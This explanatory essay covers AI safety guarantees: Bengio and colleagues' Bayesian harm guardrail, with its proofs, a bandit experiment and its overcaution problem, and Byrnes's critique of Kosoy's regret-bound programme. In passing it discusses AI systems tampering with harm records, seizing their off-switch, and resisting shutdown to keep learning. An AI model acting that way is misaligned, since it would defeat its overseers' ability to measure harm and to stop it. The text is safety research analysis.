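The result for data that are not independent is stronger, because it holds at every step. The proof tracks the quantity 1/P(true theory | data). Each observation multiplies this quantity by the probability that the mixture of all theories gave that observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave it. On average this factor is at most 1. Jean Ville published a proof in 1939 that a positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior.

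The guardrail can use this by ranking the theories from most to least probable and keeping each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always kept, so for every action, the highest risk that any kept theory predicts is never below the true risk.

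Nobody knows the prior of the true theory, and a guess low enough to be safe makes the guardrail extremely cautious. If the theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and has a prior of 2^(−1000), α must be below 10^(−302). Another theory might agree with the best one except that it predicts a disaster from one untested action. In the earlier calculation, such an exception added 30 bits to the description, which makes the theory about a billion times less probable than the best one but still far above the cut-off. The guardrail keeps this theory and a similar one for every other untested action, so it blocks all untested actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it.

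The guardrails were tested on an agent that chose among ten actions up to 25 times. An action's average reward depended on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values, which gave 1,024 equally probable theories, and the agent died if any reward exceeded a limit. With α close to 1, the cautious guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died early. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. A 95% guarantee would require α below 0.00005, where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The risk threshold for each action must also be low. With a 10% risk of death on every action, the agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 actions. Keeping the total risk below 5% over 25 actions requires a threshold of about 0.2% per action.

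The theories "this action causes harm" and "someone will record harm after this action" make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. If the system ever tampers with the records, the data will favour the second theory from then on. Bengio and colleagues note that if tampering itself counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail could block the first attempt, while both theories are still plausible.

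### Regret bounds as a foundation for safety

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, wants to base safety on guarantees of this general kind. She aims to define precisely what an AI system should achieve, so that any system that comes close to achieving it is safe, and then to prove a regret bound for some algorithm. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, explains and criticizes this programme in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, which includes her replies. He rates his confidence as low.

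Kosoy formalizes the pivotal mistake as a *trap*, a state after which regret must grow in proportion to time, whatever the agent does next. Most regret bounds for reinforcement learning assume that there are no traps or that the agent can start again, because an agent that has to try everything will eventually enter one. In her *delegative* method, the agent can either act or hand the decision to a human. It takes only actions it is fairly confident the human could have taken, and it hands over fewer decisions as it learns. If the human never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action, the agent avoids traps and its performance approaches the best possible. Its regret depends on the number of hypotheses, not the number of situations.

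A later version drops the assumption that the human never enters a trap. It requires only that the AI leave the user no worse off than they expect to be acting alone. Suppose the user has at most a 1% chance of entering a trap in the next hour. The AI imagines five courses of action that the user might take and picks the one that looks best. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the five is a trap is at most 5%, so the AI has at most a 5% chance of picking a trap, even if it mistakes every trap for an opportunity. The AI takes over only if the expected benefit outweighs that risk.

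Byrnes finds one style of argument in the programme too easy. The argument is that an AI won't seize control of its off-switch because doing so would score badly, and the regret bound rules out bad scores. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure covers every possible attack, given the assumptions, without listing the attacks. The comparison is a good answer to the complaint that the proof doesn't address off-switches specifically, and it also shows how much the proof depends on its assumptions.

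One of these is that the true hypothesis is in the class. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in the real world, partly because the world contains the computer that runs the AI. Kosoy's answer is *infra-Bayesianism*, which she developed with Alex Appel. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis can require every odd-numbered bit in a sequence to be zero and make no prediction about the others. Such a hypothesis can be true even if nobody could write down a full description of the world.

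Byrnes's main objection is that a capable system would need to invent new concepts to form its hypotheses. He argues that this takes trial and error, so the system must plan its own thinking and learn which thoughts are useful. It might then acquire goals of its own and resist being switched off so that it can keep learning. He expects that nobody will prove a regret bound for such a system without first solving this problem directly. Kosoy agrees that the system must learn how to think, and says she is trying to formalize this process. She also denies that her programme is limited to simple Bayesian algorithms, since a regret bound is a standard that any algorithm might meet.

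So they agree that a proved bound would be valuable, but disagree about whether anyone can prove one for a system that matters. The evidence so far doesn't settle this. Kosoy believes that today's deep reinforcement learning already satisfies bounds of this type in the limit where the agent cares about an ever longer future, but she says nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or the speed of convergence. Without both, a developer can't calculate how much regret to expect from a given amount of experience.
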